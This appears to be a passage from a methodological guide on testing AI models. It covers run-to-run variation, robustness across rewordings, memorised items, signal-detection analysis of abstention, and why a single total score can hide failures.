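Models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can pass on one run and fail on the next with the same prompt. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) compared AI agents that diagnose the causes of faults. With a weaker model called Luna, an agent named Codex identified the cause in 62%, 69% and 76% of cases on three runs of the same test. A rival agent ranged from 66% to 71%, so a comparison based on one run of each could have favoured either.

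A model's results can vary between runs even without deliberate randomness. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reran four models on 6,596 wordings of school maths questions, with each model always choosing the likeliest next word. Between 1.2% and 2.3% of the results changed, about equally in both directions.

Repeated runs reduce this variation but not the uncertainty from having only a sample of items. Let W be the average variance between runs of the same item, and B the variance between items in how likely the model is to pass them. With k runs of each of n items, the variance of the average pass rate is

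(B + W/k) / n.

Suppose a model passes 80% of 100 items, and the total variance of 0.16 comes half from differences between items and half from variation between runs of the same item. One run gives a 95% confidence interval of ±7.8 points, five runs give ±6.1, and infinitely many runs would give ±5.5. A single run of 200 items would also give ±5.5. The tester should average each item's runs before calculating the interval, because five runs of 100 items are not equivalent to 500 separate items.

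Repeated runs also measure consistency, which the average score doesn't. One model might pass the same 90% of items on every run, while another has an independent 90% chance of passing each item on each run. Both average 90%, but over four runs the first passes 90% of the items all four times, and the second only about 66%. A user who relies on the model for the same kind of question every day would probably prefer the first.

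Google DeepMind built a test around this stricter standard. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 easy questions with text or images, arranged in 136 families of four closely related questions. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Of the 18 models tested, the best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated runs and related questions. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest on this measure, at 92.4%, according to Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. With 136 families, a score of that size is uncertain by four or five points, so small gaps between models may be due to chance.

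The failures don't show how often models get ordinary easy questions wrong, because Kelly and colleagues started each family from a question that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four attempts. This selection also makes the test slightly unfair to those five, because it favours questions they find difficult. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so we can learn little from the results about retraction or abstention.

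The stricter score is also less reliable on small samples and more sensitive to grading errors. In the xiangqi experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 5.9% of the problems on all three attempts, but its score was zero in about half of the random subsets of 10 problems. Grading errors accumulate across runs, as they do for matched pairs. If a grader is right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect model would appear to pass only 92% of the items on all four runs.

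Repeated runs on the same afternoon can't detect changes in a model's answers over weeks. For its October 2026 report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff scored responses to 22 of the questions on five criteria, including consistency, which means giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways. They found a handful of clear failures, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer.

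However, a change over ten weeks may have occurred because the developer updated the chatbot, a web search returned different pages, or the correct answer changed. If the tester turns off web search, the library item rules out the last two causes because its text contains everything relevant to the answer. The tester should also run the models being compared in the same period and record their versions.

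Running a test of short items three to five times will usually reveal the least stable items. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeated each prompt about 100 times to map the full range of responses to data science problems. Repeating prompts that often is worthwhile for studying the variation itself, but otherwise most of those runs are better used to test more items.

### Average and worst case over rewordings

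A model may pass an item in one wording and fail it in another with the same meaning. The tester can measure this by writing several versions of each item, for instance by replacing "normally open" with "usually open", changing the order of the sentences or rearranging the answer options. *DeFAb* presented each of its formal problems in four ways.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compares the share of questions that a model answers correctly in at least one wording with the share it answers correctly in all of them. It calls the difference the reliability gap. These two shares and the average can rank models differently. Consider two imaginary models with five wordings of each item:

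| Model | Original wording | Average of five | Passed in all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 80% | 55% |
| B | 80% | 79% | 72% |

Model A leads by five points on the original wording. Averaged across wordings, the two models score almost the same, so most of A's lead came from that wording. B is much better in the worst case, which matters to anyone who can't control how users phrase a question. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compares models this way when their accuracy is within three points, using a bootstrap to check whether they differ in the share of questions they answer reliably.

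"Worst case" can also mean the lowest total for any one wording, which is less strict than counting only the items a model passes in every wording. A model that passes 80% of items in each of two wordings has a lowest total of 80%, but it may pass only 60% in both if it fails different items each time. The share passed in every wording also depends on the number of wordings. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing an item in each wording would pass about 77% of items in all five wordings if there are five, but 60% in all ten if there are ten, so every model must be tested on the same number.

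Rewording doesn't cause some of the worst-case failures, because a model can also change its answer when the prompt stays the same. The tester can measure this by running the original wording five times. If a model passes 75% of items on all five of those runs and 60% in all five wordings, it fails 40% of items in at least one wording. Rewording accounts for about 15 of those 40 points, and the other 25 come from failures that occur without it.

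A rewording must also leave the correct answer unchanged. Replacing "has the best support" with "necessarily follows" turns a question about defaults into one about strict deduction. A second person should therefore answer each new version without seeing the answer key. Reordering is safer when the text describes unranked facts or rules, as in the loops of rules where reordering changed more than half of small open models' answers. Reordering a story is riskier, because moving "they called it off" before the strike announcement could change what happened.

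Models should also be compared using more than one prompt. On CROWN-QA, Gemma-4-12B's pass rate on pairs was 20 points lower than Qwen3.5-9B's with the plain prompt but slightly higher with the best prompt. Testing with only one of these prompts would have suggested the wrong ranking for the other. If the ranking changes with the prompt, testers should report that neither model is better in general.

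### Items that a model may have memorized

A score can also rise because the model saw the items in training. Test writers guard against this by keeping some items private. Kelly and colleagues published only about 20% of their questions, and Scale AI's exam has an additional private set to check whether models have overfit to the public one.

Suppose model A scores 90% on public items and 80% on private ones, while model B scores 82% and 81%. A's lead on the public items may come from memorization, so the private scores are the fairer comparison. This holds only if the two sets are equally difficult. The tester can check this by running models whose training ended before the public items appeared, since they should do equally well on both sets.

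Generating new items is another safeguard. A program can change the numbers in the apple problem or move the library item to a clinic, and a solver can calculate the new answer. But models may learn the template without having seen the particular numbers, so the writer should also add new structures from time to time. Larger numbers can make the arithmetic harder, which would lower scores for a reason unrelated to memory.

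Matched pairs can reveal one kind of memorization by themselves. A model that has memorized "90" as the answer to the apple problem may still write "90" when the problem no longer gives the number of apples per crate. Memorization would then raise its accuracy on the originals but lower its abstention recall.

The way a writer finds new items can also bias a comparison. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. A later model may beat the current ones on these questions partly because the questions were selected for the current models' mistakes, not its own. For a fair comparison, the writer should choose items without looking at any model's responses, or use items that models outside the comparison got wrong.

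### More caution or better judgement

A model can improve its abstention score by abstaining more often, without getting better at telling which questions have answers. Suppose a new version raises abstention recall from 60% to 80% and the false abstention rate from 10% to 25%. If both versions are right whenever they answer an answerable question, balanced accuracy rises from (60 + 90)/2 = 75% to (80 + 75)/2 = 77.5%. The gap between the two abstention rates also widens, from 50 to 55 points.

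Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements such as whether a faint tone was present, separates the two explanations. It assumes that each question produces a signal of how unanswerable it seems, and that the model abstains if the signal exceeds a cut-off. Signals tend to be higher for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, but the two groups overlap. Better judgement moves the groups further apart, whereas greater caution only lowers the cut-off.

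If the signals in each group follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the distance between the groups, in standard deviations, is

d′ = z(abstention recall) − z(false abstention rate),

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. For the old version,

d′ = z(0.60) − z(0.10) = 0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.53.

For the new version,

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.25) = 0.84 − (−0.67) = 1.52.

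The model abstained more often, but it got no better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones. To reach 80% recall while keeping its false abstention rate at or below 10%, it would have needed a d′ of 2.12. The next table shows what happens to a model with a d′ of exactly 1.5 as its cut-off falls.

| False abstention rate | Abstention recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
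| 2% | 29% | 63% |
| 10% | 59% | 74% |
| 25% | 80% | 77% |
| 50% | 93% | 72% |

Balanced accuracy varies by 14 points although the model's ability to distinguish the questions stays the same. Greater caution can still be useful, since a user who would be harmed by a made-up answer may well prefer the third row to the second. But the system prompt in AbstentionBench suggests that a developer could get the same benefit by adding a line to the prompt, without training a new model.

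In Pramono and colleagues' video test, recall rose sharply for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 E4B when the prompt invited abstention. Gemini's abstentions also became much better at separating answerable from unanswerable questions, with d′ rising from about 1.6 to 2.7. Gemma's d′ fell from about 1.7 to 1.3, so its gain in recall came entirely from abstaining more readily.

Chance also affects d′. With 100 questions of each kind, the values of 1.53 and 1.52 each have a 95% interval of about ±0.4, so a moderate improvement could have gone unnoticed. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% makes d′ infinite. To avoid this, the usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of abstentions and 1 to the number of questions before calculating each rate.

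The assumption of normal distributions with equal spread may also be wrong. If it is, d′ can change when only the cut-off moves. A tester can check this by running the same items with several prompts that ask for different degrees of caution and plotting recall against the false abstention rate. If model A's curve lies above model B's everywhere, A is better at distinguishing unanswerable questions from answerable ones at every level of caution. If the curves cross, the better model depends on how many false abstentions the user will accept.

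### Two attempts to train better abstention

Two studies from October 2026 show how these checks apply to real improvements. In experiments on training models to "fail gracefully", Arora and colleagues gave small Qwen models maths problems with prompts at five levels of caution, ranging from an instruction to attempt every answer to an instruction to avoid guessing. The reward for abstaining, c, rose with the level of caution.

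On AIME, an American maths competition, the most cautious prompt reduced the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its share of right answers fell by only 3.1 points. The model must have abstained on about 73% of the problems. If it had chosen them at random, its share of right answers would have dropped from about 21% to 6%, but it stayed near 18%. The trained model was therefore distinguishing problems it could solve from problems it couldn't.

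Simply rewarding abstention was not enough to produce this result. With a standard reinforcement learning method, a model could learn to abstain on everything, because right answers then became so rare that training had almost nothing to reinforce. Arora and colleagues instead maximized

(1 − c) × log P(right) + c × log(1 − P(wrong)).

As the probability of a right answer approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the training keeps pushing the model to solve problems. In Minesweeper, where the model could stop taking risks before hitting a mine, this method with c = 0.5 raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4%, which greater caution alone would not normally do, and cut errors from 17.0% to 6.0%.

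The results on AbstentionBench are harder to interpret. The trained model's average F1 rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as it was prompted to be more cautious, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary Qwen model. But 3,678 of the 8,220 questions were unanswerable, so a program that always abstained would have an F1 of about 0.62 on all the questions pooled together. The rise in F1 could come largely from more frequent abstention, and we would need the two abstention rates to tell. The grading also differed, since a program checked the trained model's output for the exact words "I don't know", while a language model graded the ordinary model's responses.

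In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to decide which answers to show, without changing the answering model, Qwen3-14B. After Qwen3-14B answered a question, the selector, a modified copy of the same model trained on 8,000 earlier answers, estimated the probability that the answer was right. The system showed the answer if that probability exceeded a threshold t and otherwise abstained. They compared the selector's estimate with the original model's own estimate, which was adjusted on a separate set of questions.

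The table gives averages over thresholds t of 0.65 and 0.85. A right answer scores 1 − t, a wrong answer scores −t, and abstaining scores 0.

| Questions | Method | Share answered | Errors among answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Original estimate | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| TriviaQA | Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |
| NQ-Open | Original estimate | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
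| NQ-Open | Learned selector | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the system answered more questions and made a smaller share of errors, which a change in caution alone doesn't explain. The selector's AUROC, which doesn't depend on any threshold, rose from 0.779 to 0.852. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, d′ rose from about 1.1 to 1.5. Most of the increase in the share of questions answered came at the 0.85 threshold, where only two of 2,000 answers had passed under the original estimate.

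On NQ-Open, a set of real search-engine questions, the selector also ranked answers better than the original estimate did, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648. Yet both methods scored worse than a system that always abstained, which would have scored 0. Terven and colleagues had calibrated the selector on TriviaQA, and its probabilities were too high for the new questions. At the 0.65 threshold, fewer than 35% of its answers should have been wrong, but 45.7% were. A model can therefore get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones and still have a badly placed threshold.

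Terven and colleagues also tried changing how the answering model itself learned to abstain, by making the reward depend on the stated threshold. This raised the TriviaQA score by 0.036 on average, twice the selector's gain of 0.018. But the effect ranged from −0.019 to 0.075 over three training runs with different random seeds, and its 99% interval included zero. The selector's gain was similar in all three runs, with an interval of 0.010 to 0.026. They used 99% intervals because they had planned five comparisons. If they had trained each version only once, they might have chosen the wrong method.

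Automatic grading also raised doubts because it accepted only answers that exactly matched a listed one. A person checked 150 responses with help from ChatGPT and found that 40 of those marked wrong were right. Correcting these grades barely changed the selector's advantage on TriviaQA. On NQ-Open, the selector's score rose to −0.004, with an interval that included zero, so always abstaining might not be better there.

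All the questions in TriviaQA and NQ-Open have answers, so the selector learned when this model was likely to be wrong. The experiment doesn't test whether the selector can recognize an unanswerable question.

### Why one total can hide a failure

After checking these explanations, a tester may want to combine the results for retraction, abstention and observability into one score. Suppose each block has 100 items:

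| Model | Retraction | Abstention | Observability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 50% | 80% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| C, before training | 85% | 60% | 80% | 75% |
| C, after training | 85% | 90% | 65% | 80% |

Models A and B have the same total, but A may not distinguish observable from unobservable cases at all, since always giving the same answer would also score 50% on a balanced block. Training raised C's total by five points, but C now does worse when missing evidence justifies a definite "no". Training that only made a model more cautious could produce this pattern, because caution helps on unanswerable questions but hurts on the observable half of the observability items.

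The total also depends on how many items each block contains. With 200 abstention items instead of 100, A would score 84% and B would still score 80%. Averaging the three block scores removes this effect, but a high score in one block can still make up for a failure in another.

A total score can detect a smaller improvement than the block scores can, if the improvement is spread evenly over all three blocks. When a model scores 80%, the interval is about ±4.5 points for the total on 300 items, compared with ±8 for each block. A total is also reasonable when someone has to choose a single model and can state how much each kind of failure matters to them. The tester should then publish the weights with the three block scores.

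A stricter rule is more suitable for claiming that one model has better judgement than another overall. The tester decides in advance how large a loss in any block is acceptable, say five points, and requires the better model to show a gain in at least one block without a larger loss in any other. Testing for a gain in three blocks requires a significance threshold of about 0.017 in each. To rule out a five-point loss in a block, the whole interval for the difference must lie above −5, and with 100 items per block the interval will often be too wide for this.
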